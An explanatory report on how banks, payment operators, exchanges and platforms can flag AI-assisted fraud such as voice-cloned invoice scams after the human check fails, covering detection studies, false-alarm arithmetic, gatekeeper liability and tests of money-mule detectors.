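# Can banks, payment companies and platforms catch AI-assisted deception after it has fooled people?

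## How a deception that fools a person can still be flagged later

Banks, payment companies, online platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges use fraud monitoring to find transactions and accounts that may be used for crime. This monitoring has taken on a second role now that artificial intelligence (AI) tools can copy a voice from a short recording, put another person's face on a video call or invent a plausible job applicant. These tools weaken the human check, where a person must judge whether a request, caller, document or applicant is genuine.

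Fooling a person rarely completes a fraud. The money still has to move from one account to another and end up somewhere the fraudster can spend it, and companies that were never exposed to the deception handle those movements. Such a company is a downstream monitor, a third party that handles a later step of the scheme and can see signs of it there. Its systems can raise an alert, called an anomaly flag, when an action departs from what is normal for an account, a customer or a network. How far these flags can make up for weakened human checks depends on what each company can see and how it responds.

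### One invoice scam, from first message to cash-out

Suppose a small building firm owes a timber merchant £23,000, which is close to the average loss per case for invoice scams on business accounts in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. A fraudster has broken into the merchant's email and writes to the firm's bookkeeper, in the usual thread, that the merchant has changed banks. The bookkeeper is careful and wants to hear this from someone. The fraudster calls in the cloned voice of the merchant's credit controller and confirms the new account number. The bookkeeper then logs in on the office computer and pays.

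The account belongs to a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on, in this case a student who believes this is a part-time job. The student forwards the money to a second account, whose holder buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a wallet the fraudster controls. Three weeks later, the real merchant asks why nobody has paid the bill.

Stolen funds rarely go straight to the fraudster's own account, according to *Authorised Payment Fraud*, a guide for policymakers from the London think tank RUSI (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026). They usually pass through other people's accounts first, and each extra account brings in another company that holds part of the evidence.

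| Step | Third party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and call | Email provider, phone network | Logins to the mailbox; where a call came from and how long it lasted | Whether the new bank details are false |
| Human check | None | – | – |
| Payment | Sending bank (the building firm's) | The firm's payment history, the device, the amount, the fact that the payee is new | The emails and the call; the money's path after arrival |
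| Arrival | Receiving bank (the student's) | The account's age, its usual income, how fast money leaves it | Why the firm sent the money |
| Onward transfer | The next bank or payment company | Money coming in and going out of its own customer's account | The original victim |
| Conversion | Cryptocurrency exchange | The customer's identity documents, the deposit, the wallet that receives the coins | Where the deposit came from before the last bank; who controls the wallet |

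A payment that looks ordinary to the sending bank can look strange to the receiving bank. For example, the sending bank may see a building firm paying a supplier, while the receiving bank sees that an account that normally takes in a few hundred pounds in wages has just received £23,000 from a building firm and been emptied within the hour.

Some arrangements combine information held by different institutions. A payee-name check, known as confirmation of payee, lets the sending bank see whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the destination account. Jones and colleagues consider this particularly relevant to impersonation by email. Early British data suggest that the check reduced some types of fraud at the banks that adopted it first, but Jones and colleagues call the evidence of an effect on fraud across the whole system limited. They also describe central operators that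 score payments using data from many banks, and links through which a bank can learn from the phone network whether a customer is on a call while paying. Few customers discuss a supplier's invoice with a stranger while paying it, so a call at that moment can be a sign of the deception itself.

### How well people recognise cloned voices and faked video

At the human check itself, everything rests on the bookkeeper's ear. Experiments give the bookkeeper poor odds, though better than a coin toss.

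A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found that people detected fakes with 55.5 per cent accuracy across all media and 62 per cent for audio. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which cites those figures, reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged real recordings and clips from 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9 per cent in a similar game in 2021, but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services. They had also grown more suspicious of real people, accepting 64.1 per cent of genuine recordings as genuine, down from 72.7 per cent in 2021. The catch rate at work is probably lower than in the game, because a bookkeeper could not do the job while doubting a third of real suppliers. Players also know to expect fakes, can replay each clip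 and learn the right answer after every guess.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) came closer to office conditions, because about half of their listeners had no warning. They cloned 220 speakers with a commercial tool, played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked only whether the same person was speaking. Listeners matched a clone to its real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" for about 11 per cent of pairs, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time. A separate group of 300, asked to pick out AI voices, recognised 60.8 per cent of the clones.

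Other recent studies mostly fit this range. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people labelled clones as human 70 per cent of the time, real voices 72 per cent, and generic AI voices, which aren't modelled on a particular person, 39 per cent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), people who listened to scam-call scripts were only 37.5 per cent accurate even with generic voices, but 22 participants are too few to settle much. Distraction seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), accuracy was 68 per cent when participants only listened and 66 per cent when they also did a second task. With video alongside, it rose to 75 per cent.

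People do slightly better with deepfake video. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed short clips of public figures to 195 young adults. The participants identified 72 per cent of the fakes and 79 per cent of the real clips, and were equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people identified 73.3 per cent of the fakes. In *Is this real?*, human viewers beat a detection algorithm on videos, though they struggled with still images. All of these experiments used recordings. On a live call, like the one that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay out about $25 million in 2024, the viewer also has a superior waiting for an answer.

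So a forewarned person probably catches between 60 and 75 per cent of good fakes, and an unwarned person fewer. AI can also help with what the caller says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI model in a text chat raised people's real donations to charity by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

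### Why the payment looks normal

When the bookkeeper confirms the transfer, the scheme becomes authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a deceived account holder makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud, someone else makes it, for example with stolen card details. UK Finance counted £576.4 million in losses to APP fraud in 2025, up 19 per cent from 2024, and £703.4 million to unauthorised fraud.

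Much bank monitoring was developed to catch intruders. It looks for signs that someone other than the customer is using the account, such as an unfamiliar device, a login from a new country or an unusual burst of spending. But in the invoice scam, the customer's own bookkeeper makes the payment, using the usual computer and the right password, and will enter any security code the bank sends. A stronger identity check would only confirm the bookkeeper's identity.

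The only signs left for the sending bank to notice are a new payee and perhaps the size of the payment, and neither stands out much for a business. UK Finance points out that firms regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot, and 68 per cent of invoice-scam losses in 2025 fell on business accounts. According to the same report, the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, but the report gives no equivalent figure for APP fraud.

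An invoice scam is one of the easier authorised push payment (APP) frauds to flag, because the bookkeeper means to pay the merchant but the money goes to someone else. UK Finance calls this malicious redirection, and a payee-name check can catch the mismatch. In an investment or romance scam, the victim pays the person or company they intend to pay, so the name matches. UK Finance calls this malicious payee fraud, and it made up about three-quarters of APP losses in 2025. These scams often begin with small payments that do not look unusual, so the later, larger ones go to a payee the victim has paid before.

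### What a flag sets off

A flag is an estimate that something may be wrong. It does not itself move or hold any money. The company then decides how far to interfere.

Before the money leaves, the sending bank can refuse the payment automatically, or show a warning and let the customer decide. Warnings cost little but can lose their effect, and Jones and colleagues warn of "message fatigue" when they have little to do with the transaction. A hold, which delays or freezes a payment or account, gives time to investigate the flag. Mexico and Brazil have introduced waiting periods between adding a new payee and making the first transfer, even when nothing looks suspicious.

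During a hold, the bank often calls the customer. In a branch, staff can speak to the customer in person, and in Britain they can call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. UK Finance reports 12,034 such emergency calls in 2025 and £58.8 million kept from fraudsters. In one case, two customers had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and came to the branch because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. A member of staff called the police, which stopped the second payment, and officers arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van.

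Once the money has left, how much can be recovered depends mostly on speed. British banks share a platform that lets the sending bank open a case in real time and alert the receiving bank, which may then freeze whatever is left. Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have set up anti-scam centres to trace payments from bank to bank. South African banks tried a simpler version, a crisis room for tracing stolen money across institutions. Jones and colleagues report that it raised recoveries by 30 to 40 per cent.

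A bank that suspects crime must also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. The report may help an investigation months later, but it does not bring the money back. The bank must also be careful not to tip off the customer it has reported.

Detecting a fraud, stopping it and recovering the money are therefore three separate things. Suppose the student's bank raises a flag when £15,000 of the £23,000 has already gone. The bank has detected the fraud, but it didn't stop the bookkeeper's payment and can recover at most £8,000 from that account. If the first flag comes from the cryptocurrency exchange after the coins have left, the exchange has detected the fraud but can't call the coins back, though their movements may remain visible on a public ledger.

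According to UK Finance, victims of invoice scams got back 48 per cent of their losses in 2025. That figure combines money recovered from the receiving account with refunds that banks paid from their own funds, so it doesn't measure how often a flag came in time.

### The case for a backstop, and two doubts

The argument for relying on later flags is that they use different evidence from the human check. A better voice clone will convince more bookkeepers, but £23,000 in a student's account will look just as unusual to the receiving bank. The bank also doesn't need to know that AI was involved to flag the payment.

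If people are fooled more often, more fraud will succeed even if monitors keep the same detection rate, the share of fraudulent actions they flag. Suppose people stop 70 of every 100 attempts and monitors stop half of the other 30, so that 15 succeed. If better clones mean that people stop only 40, monitors that still stop half of the remaining 60 will let 30 through, doubling the number of victims.

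The first doubt about the backstop is whether a flag will stop the payment. When a bank warns or calls a customer, it leaves the decision to the person the fraudster has already convinced. The bookkeeper will sincerely explain that this is a regular supplier and that they have just spoken on the phone. UK Finance says that investment scam victims who trust the payee are likely to go ahead whatever the warning. So even if the flag doesn't depend on how convincing the lie was, whether it stops the payment often does. The problem is smaller at the receiving bank, which can question or freeze the mule's account without having to convince the victim.

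The other doubt is whether the monitor has enough reason to act. Holds and calls take staff time, and because fraud is rare among payments, many of them will affect honest customers. Jones and colleagues warn that too much friction can drive people away from formal financial services. Stopping a payment largely benefits the victim, who may be another company's customer. UK Finance complains that banks are the only British sector with a duty to reimburse, although two-thirds of APP cases begin online. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing that bill, but their incentives do differ from those of a platform, which can earn money from a fraudulent advert and bear none of the loss. Reimbursement rules give the company that must cover the loss a reason to invest in preventing it, which Jones and colleagues count among the rules' purposes.

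## Theory: what flags can catch, and when a company will act on them

### Why most flags are false alarms

Scams make up a tiny share of payments, so a monitor that is right about 99 per cent of honest payments can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Three ratios describe its performance:

- Detection rate = flagged scams ÷ all scams
- False positive rate = flagged honest payments ÷ all honest payments
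- Precision = flagged scams ÷ all flagged payments

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are scams, and its system has a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The system flags 60 scams and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest payments. Its precision is 60 ÷ 10,059, or about 0.6 per cent. Staff who called every flagged customer would speak to about 167 honest people for each victim.

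The general formula uses q for the base rate (the share of all payments that are scams), d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

precision = qd ÷ (qd + (1 − q)f)

Because q is so small, raising d barely improves precision. A system that caught all 100 scams but flagged the same number of honest payments would still have a precision of only 1 per cent. Lowering f helps far more. To reach a precision of 20 per cent while still catching 60 scams, the bank can flag only 240 honest payments, a false positive rate of about 0.024 per cent, or one in every 4,200.

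Banks can get closer to that figure by looking only where scams are common. Suppose 80 of the 100 scams fall among 20,000 large payments to new payees. A system that checks only those payments, with the same two rates, catches 48 scams and raises 199 false flags, a precision of 19 per cent. It misses all 20 scams outside the group. The 1 per cent false-flag rate is also harder to achieve within the group, because honest payments there look more like scams than the average payment does.

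If AI tools make scams cheaper to attempt, precision will improve because more payments will be scams. With 300 scams per million payments instead of 100, the same system would flag 180 of them and have a precision of 1.8 per cent. Each flag would deserve more attention, but missed scams would rise from 40 to 120.

### When a second check helps

A flag is most useful when it catches deceptions that people miss. The share of deceptions that succeed is the share that people miss multiplied by the share of those that flags also miss.

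Suppose people miss 40 per cent of deceptions. If flags also miss 40 per cent, whether or not a person was fooled, 16 per cent get through both checks (0.4 × 0.4). But a deceived customer may reassure the bank. If flags therefore miss 80 per cent of the deceptions that fooled people, 32 per cent get through (0.4 × 0.8), only a fifth fewer than the 40 per cent that would get through without flags.

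A bank could easily overlook this problem when testing its system. Flags that miss 80 per cent of the convincing deceptions and about 13 per cent of the crude ones miss only 40 per cent overall, because most attempts in this example are crude. A test on all attempts would therefore give the same result as if the flags and the human check were independent. To be useful, the test has to focus on cases where the human check has already failed.

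Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in securities fraud, where lawyers, accountants and investment banks all work on the same deal. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, extends the theory of these third parties, or gatekeepers, to cases where one firm's ability to deter fraud depends on the others. It finds gaps in American securities law that arise from splitting the work among several firms, and proposes making them cooperate. In payments, the equivalent would be for the sending bank to tell the receiving bank about its doubts, so that the receiving bank can judge for itself even if the customer has reassured the sending bank.

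### The race between the flag and the cash-out

The delay before a bank freezes a mule's account includes the time its system takes to detect suspicious activity and the time before a member of staff reviews the alert. If money leaves the account at a constant rate over a period T, and the bank freezes the account at time t, a share of 1 − t/T remains.

In the invoice scam, suppose the £23,000 leaves the student's account at a steady rate over one hour. If the system raises a flag after 10 minutes and an analyst freezes the account 20 minutes later, £11,500 is still there. If the flag sits in a queue for an hour, all the money is gone before the analyst sees it.

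False alarms lengthen that queue. If each alert takes ten minutes to examine, the 10,059 flags in the earlier example would take almost 1,700 hours. At 20 per cent precision, there would be 300 flags, which would take 50 hours. Lowering the false positive rate can therefore help a company recover more money even if its system catches no additional scams.

The one advantage of waiting is better evidence. When the £23,000 arrives, the receiving bank sees an odd payment that could be a refund or an inheritance. After most of the money has left again, the bank can be much surer that it was fraud, but there is less money left to save. An automatic hold avoids this choice but delays honest customers' payments.

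Late flags are more useful in scams with repeated payments. A bank that identifies an investment scam after the second transfer probably can't recover those two payments, but it may still prevent the next five.

### Why detectors get worse with time

A detector that works well when a bank installs it will usually catch less a year later. Offenders can cause this decline without knowing how the detector works, just by repeating the methods that succeed and dropping the ones that fail.

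Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of one kind of scam and 30 per cent of another, and each kind makes up half of all scams. The overall detection rate is 60 per cent. Of every 100 scams, 5 of the easily caught kind and 35 of the other kind succeed. If next month's scams copy this month's successes in the same proportions, seven in eight will be of the kind that is harder to catch, and the detection rate will fall to 37.5 per cent without any change in the software.

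Banks can retrain their systems on new cases, but they learn about those cases late. A detector learns from labels, which record which past payments were scams. The label for a missed scam normally arrives when the victim complains, which took three weeks in the invoice scam. An investment scam victim may believe in the investment for months, and some victims never report the loss. Until someone complains, the bank's records list the payment as legitimate, and a system trained on those records learns to treat similar payments as safe.

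Late labels also inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 scams and the bank has confirmed all 60, but only 10 of the other 40 victims have complained so far. The bank knows of 70 scams, so it calculates a detection rate of 86 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent.

When a bank blocks a payment outright, it may never find out whether the payment was honest, which leaves another gap in its records. Honest customers also change their habits, and a new way of paying or a popular new shop can raise the false positive rate until the system has seen enough examples. Signs that offenders cannot easily avoid, such as the rapid emptying of a mule's account, probably stay useful for longer.

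### When it pays to act

Whether a company acts on a flag depends on what a scam costs it and what a false alarm costs it. Suppose a bank estimates that a payment has a probability p of being a scam, and would bear a share b of the loss L. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × b × L. Stopping it costs nothing if it is a scam, but if it is honest the bank pays c in staff time and annoyed customers, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Stopping the payment is cheaper when

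p × b × L > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c ÷ (c + bL)

The right-hand side is the threshold. The average loss per APP case in Britain in 2025 was £2,323, according to UK Finance. If L is £2,323 and c is assumed to be £10, a bank that bears the whole loss should act when the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.4 per cent. The threshold rises to 0.9 per cent for a bank that bears half the loss, and to 8 per cent for a company that bears a twentieth.

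By these thresholds, a precision of 0.6 per cent can be high enough to act on. If all of the system's flags are equally suspicious, a bank that bears the full loss gains by acting on every one, because stopping 60 scams saves it about £139,000 and the 9,999 false alarms cost about £100,000. A bank that bears half the loss saves only £70,000, so it would do better to ignore the flags.

The rule's most doubtful assumption is that acting always stops the scam. If a phone call to the customer works only one time in five, the saving falls to a fifth, and the threshold for a bank with full liability rises from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent. The rule also assumes that the bank's probabilities are accurate and that the bank has enough staff to act on every flag above the threshold. The right threshold also varies with the payment. For the £23,000 invoice it would be 0.04 per cent if a false alarm still cost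 £10, although delaying a firm's large payment may well cost more. A fine or bad publicity would add to bL and lower the threshold.

Some companies also earn money from the suspect. A platform that removes an advertiser gives up the revenue r that this advertiser would have brought in, whether the advertiser is honest or not. Adding r to the cost of acting changes the rule to

p > (c + r) ÷ (c + bL)

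The effect is largest when the company bears little of the loss, as these figures show for an assumed r of £50.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Threshold with no revenue from the suspect | Threshold with £50 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 48% |

Once r is as large as bL, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and the company loses money by removing even a suspect it knows to be a fraudster. At a 5 per cent share of the loss, only £116 of revenue is enough to reach that point. Real companies set such thresholds. Meta, for example, used one for banning advertisers.

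### Making third parties liable

Lawmakers can lower the threshold by raising b. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gives the standard account of this strategy, known as gatekeeper liability. The liability falls on private parties who did not commit the misconduct but could disrupt it by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

Kraakman set four conditions for imposing liability on gatekeepers. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies them to internet companies. First, there must be serious misconduct that feasible penalties can't deter. Second, the gatekeepers must not have enough incentive of their own to prevent it. Third, they must be able to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives the wrongdoers have. Fourth, the law must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable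 cost.

Payment scams meet the first two conditions fairly well. The fraudster may be abroad under a false name, out of reach of any penalty, and the bank may bear little of the victim's loss. Reliability is harder to establish, because a fraudster turned away by one bank can try another. A bank with strict checks may then report a fall in fraud when some of that fraud has moved to its competitors. Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the false positive rate.

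Kraakman also distinguished several roles for gatekeepers. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who seem bad on simple criteria, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. Banks play all three roles when they file suspicious activity reports, reject payments and follow a customer's account for years. A platform that sells an advert to a company it has never dealt with can act as a bouncer, but it has little of the knowledge a chaperone needs.

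The main objection to liability is that honest customers share the cost. Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers who face liability raise their prices to cover it, which may drive out only the law-abiding clients. A £5 account fee might deter a student, but it will not deter a fraudster who expects to steal £23,000. Hamdani also accepts that liability makes gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, so the case for it depends on which effect is larger.

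*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists two flaws in relying on gatekeepers: they depend financially on the clients they monitor, and they may look for ways to escape liability without preventing any wrongdoing. A liability rule can even encourage them not to check for wrongdoing. Zittrain describes two early American defamation cases against online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor because it mistakenly believed the company could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court gave Prodigy the heavier responsibilities of a publisher because it had tried to screen out objectionable messages, though the court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode that decision the following year, but any rule that makes a company liable because it checked still has the same problem.

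### How large fines can produce useless reports

Liability can also make a company raise too many flags. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem for money laundering. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and receives a suspicious or reassuring signal, neither of which is conclusive. The bank can file a report at some cost. It pays a fine if it files no report and the authorities later prosecute the transaction as money laundering, but it pays no fine for reporting an honest customer.

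The bank reports a transaction when the fine it expects for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report. In the threshold rule, this expected fine replaces bL. A moderate fine makes the bank report only suspicious transactions, and a very large one makes it report everything.

Suppose 1 per cent of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. A transaction with a suspicious signal then has an 8.3 per cent chance of being money laundering, and one with a reassuring signal has a 0.11 per cent chance. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $50 and the authorities uncover one in ten unreported cases. The bank then benefits from reporting suspicious transactions if the fine is above $6,000, or somewhat higher if monitoring also costs money. If the fine is above about $446,000, the bank benefits from reporting the reassuring ones too. It then reports every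 transaction, so the share of reports that concern real money laundering drops from 8.3 per cent to 1 per cent.

Investigators can't tell from such reports where to look, because in Takáts's model a short report cannot convey how suspicious the bank was. As the fine increases, successful prosecutions therefore rise at first, then fall back to the level they would have reached with no reports. Monitoring and reporting also cost money, so Takáts concludes that excessive fines can be worse than none.

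Takáts recommends two counterintuitive remedies, lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that banks take account of how each extra report makes the others less useful. In the model, fines should even fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then investigate more, which already raises the bank's risk of exposure.

The evidence for the model is mixed. American banks filed more and more reports after 1996 while money laundering prosecutions declined from 1999, which fits the model, but Takáts himself describes the evidence as scattered. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues regard crying wolf as a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address. The main objection comes from an Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues,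 2019), which compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Banks reported more after inspections, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute the model, in which more pressure also helps up to a point, but it suggests that regulators cannot assume they have passed that point whenever reports increase.

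The same logic applies to the warnings banks show customers. Suppose a warning costs the bank a penny and stops one scam in ten. If the bank is fully liable for an average loss of £2,323, it should show the warning whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 0.004 per cent. That is below the base rate of 0.01 per cent in the earlier example, so without better information the bank would show the warning on every payment. Customers would soon tire of it, and it would stop fewer than one scam in ten.

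### When the suspect is a paying customer

Most research on the revenue problem is about online platforms. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms each time they reach a user, for example with an advert. Harmful firms gain more from each contact than safe firms do, and they cause more damage. The platform can spend money to detect and block the harmful firms.

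Suppose a scam advertiser gains £60 from each contact and costs the user £100, while an honest advertiser gains £20 and does no harm. Victims can't recover anything from the scammers. The platform charges £20 per contact, the most that honest advertisers will pay, so scammers keep £40. Raising the price would drive out the honest advertisers first, as Hamdani feared.

With no liability, the platform earns £20 from every scam contact and has no reason to spend on screening. It starts to screen only when its expected liability per contact exceeds that £20, which is the threshold rule's revenue condition. Full liability of £100 would achieve this, but Hua and Spier find that the best level may be lower, because a platform that bears all the harm can spend too much on screening. In this example their formula gives £60, so the platform loses a net £40 on each scam contact it fails to block. That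 £40 equals the user's £100 loss minus the scammer's £60 gain.

That subtraction is hard to accept for fraud. The model counts the harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society, weighted equally with anyone else's. This makes sense for a manufacturer of cheap but risky goods, whose sales have some value, but a scammer's profit is stolen money. If the £40 that the scammer keeps doesn't count, the net loss from each contact is £80, and full liability gives the platform exactly the right incentive. The argument for partial liability is therefore much weaker for scams than for the defective products that the model also covers.

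A better argument for limiting liability is the harm to honest users whom the company blocks by mistake. Hamdani argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that full liability would lead internet providers to censor too much, because their incentives differ from those of their users. Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs the bank £10 and the customer another £100, perhaps because a purchase falls through. Under the threshold rule, the bank should block a payment when the chance of fraud reaches 110 ÷ (110 + 2,323), or 4.5 per cent. A bank that bears the whole fraud loss but only its own £10 will block at 0.4 per cent and stop far too many honest payments. It would choose the right threshold if it bore one-eleventh of the fraud loss, the same share that it bears of the cost of a false alarm. Making the bank compensate wrongly blocked customers would be another way to correct its threshold.

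Hua and Spier's main model leaves such mistakes out. In an extension that includes them, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because blocking honest firms costs the platform revenue and so makes it screen less. Whether a company blocks too much or too little therefore depends on how much of each cost it bears. Spier and Van Loo (2025) think platforms have tended to do too little. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, they argue that economics cannot justify a broad legal shield for platforms that profit from bad actors and could use automated monitoring against them.

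Competition for customers could in principle replace liability. Hua and Spier show that a shopping platform does not need to be held liable if buyers can see how carefully it screens sellers and take all the possible harm into account, because they will pay less on a platform that screens badly. But few bank customers can compare detection rates before they open an account, and people who see a fraudulent advert have not agreed to deal with the advertiser. Hua and Spier also assume that a platform charges every advertiser the same price. They note that a platform that could charge suspected bad actors more would have a stronger reason to keep them, so it would need to face a higher level of liability before it removed them.

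## Tests of detection systems on payment data

To count the scams a detector misses, researchers need payments or accounts already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. Banks seldom publish such records, so researchers have used old cases, simulated customers or data shared by a single bank.

### Account applications and the 5 per cent limit

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) made public the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which covers fraud in online applications for bank accounts, a step before any payment. Fraudsters apply with a stolen or invented identity, then run up debt or receive stolen money. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software.

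The original data were eight months of applications to a large consumer bank, and about 1 per cent of them were fraudulent. To protect the applicants, the team added random noise to the records and trained a generative model on them. The model produced six sets of a million artificial applications each, with statistical patterns similar to those in the original data.

A detector scores each application, and the bank flags those that score above a cut-off it chooses. Lowering the cut-off raises the detection rate, which reaches 100 per cent when the bank flags everyone. Researchers can therefore compare two detectors fairly only if both wrongly flag the same share of honest applicants. Jesus and colleagues set that share at 5 per cent, a limit that clients in the industry typically impose because each rejected honest applicant may take their business elsewhere. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*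 (2022), which uses more than 500,000 applications to a large retail bank, sets the same limit for the same reason.

At this limit, the detection rate was 75.4 per cent on the bank's real data but only 56 per cent for a model trained and tested on the artificial data. Scores on the public, artificial data therefore probably understate what the same methods would catch at the bank.

A false-positive limit of 5 per cent is tolerable for account applications but not for payments. Among 100,000 applications with 1,000 frauds, the better of those two results would catch 754 frauds and wrongly flag 4,950 honest applicants, a precision of 13 per cent. Among a million payments with 100 scams, the same rates would produce almost 50,000 false flags and 75 true ones. A detector that does well at 5 per cent may do badly at the much lower false-positive rates that payment monitoring requires.

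The best models also wrongly flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. In one version of the data, the team removed a useful pattern after the first six months, and models trained on those months did much worse on the last two. The team designed the data to cause this decline, but it shows how testing on data from a single period can make a detector look better than it is.

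### Finding mule accounts

Two recent papers test whether a bank can identify money mules among its customers. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) uses five years of Indian bank records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, part of India's central bank. The data contain 94,063 labelled accounts, of which investigators had confirmed 2,488 as mules. Ahmad and Deodhar both work at Quantiphi, an AI company.

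A conventional model reduces each account to a row of numbers, such as how many payments it made and how large they were. A graph method also keeps the links between accounts, such as a shared address or payments to the same person. Ahmad and Deodhar's model passes information along these links in three steps, so an account's score depends partly on the accounts around it.

The researchers held back 14,110 accounts for testing, including 373 mule accounts, and compared their model with another graph model and several conventional ones. For the last two columns of the table below, they chose each model's cut-off using separate data.

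| Model | Mules among the 100 highest scores | Mules among the 500 highest scores | Mules caught at the chosen cut-off | Honest accounts flagged at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's graph model | 92 | 340 | 337 | 68 |
| RelGNN (graph) | 96 | 338 | 295 | 76 |
| XGBoost (conventional) | 99 | 281 | 236 | 88 |
| LightGBM (conventional) | 98 | 282 | 222 | 58 |

At its cut-off, the graph model flagged 90 per cent of the mule accounts and 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones, and 83 per cent of the accounts it flagged were mules. But a bank that can investigate only 100 accounts would gain nothing from the model, because the links between accounts help to find the less obvious mules, which a small team would never reach.

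The precision is high in large part because 2.6 per cent of these accounts were mules. If only one account in a thousand were a mule, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 15 per cent.

Timing is a bigger problem. Ahmad and Deodhar scored each mule on its history up to one day before the investigation concluded, when the stolen money may already have been gone. Their result shows that a model can largely reproduce the investigators' conclusions, but not that it could do so before the cash-out. They also divided the accounts at random rather than by date, so the test doesn't show how well the model would detect future mules. The test counts any mule the investigators missed as honest, so some of the 68 false alarms may have been correct.

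Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system for detecting money mules that is in daily use at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. It uses LightGBM with 280 measures of each customer's behaviour and circumstances. In a month of live operation it raised 302 alerts, and analysts confirmed 89 per cent of those they reviewed. The bank's older rules had produced 211 alerts a month, 61 per cent of them correct. If those rates applied to every alert, the number of mules correctly flagged rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

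That is good evidence that the new system makes better use of the analysts' time, but the number of mules it misses is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues report a detection rate of 82 per cent on past cases that someone had reviewed. Analysts can investigate only about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the system scores each week, and a mule whom nobody investigated is not counted as a miss.

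At OCBC, a language model turns the main reasons for a score into a short explanation for the analyst, but doesn't decide whom to flag. The bank tried three models, and the one it chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy in a trial on 20 confirmed mules. A common error across the three was to exaggerate how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold. Analysts said the explanations helped them judge alerts quickly. Reading a fluent case for suspicion may also make analysts more likely to confirm it, which could account for part of the 89 per cent.

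### What a payment system can see that a bank cannot

A graph built from one bank's records ends where the money leaves that bank, but the operator of the payment system can follow the money further. *Project Hertha* tested how much this wider view would add. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England.

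In the test, the operator saw payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, and a coded identifier for each sender and receiver. Each bank saw only its own customers, but knew who they were and how they used cash and other payment methods.

The project team used AI models trained on anonymised bank data to simulate 1.8 million customer accounts at eight artificial banks, with 308 million transactions over a year. It then added 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten kinds, based on published reports and expert advice. The schemes involved about 1 per cent of accounts. Each detector flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it rated riskiest, so none could improve its score just by flagging more accounts.

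| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The Hub describes the overall gain as 12 per cent more illicit accounts found, or five percentage points. The gain was largest for new kinds of scheme and for schemes spread across many accounts at several banks. The number of flags roughly equalled the number of illicit accounts, so about half of the flags in the best arrangement were correct, and about 0.5 per cent of honest accounts were flagged.

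Banks did worse when they replaced their own scores with the operator's. They did best when their models used past investigations to learn in which cases the operator's scores were reliable. For that to work, banks would have to keep telling the operator which of its suspicions had proved right.

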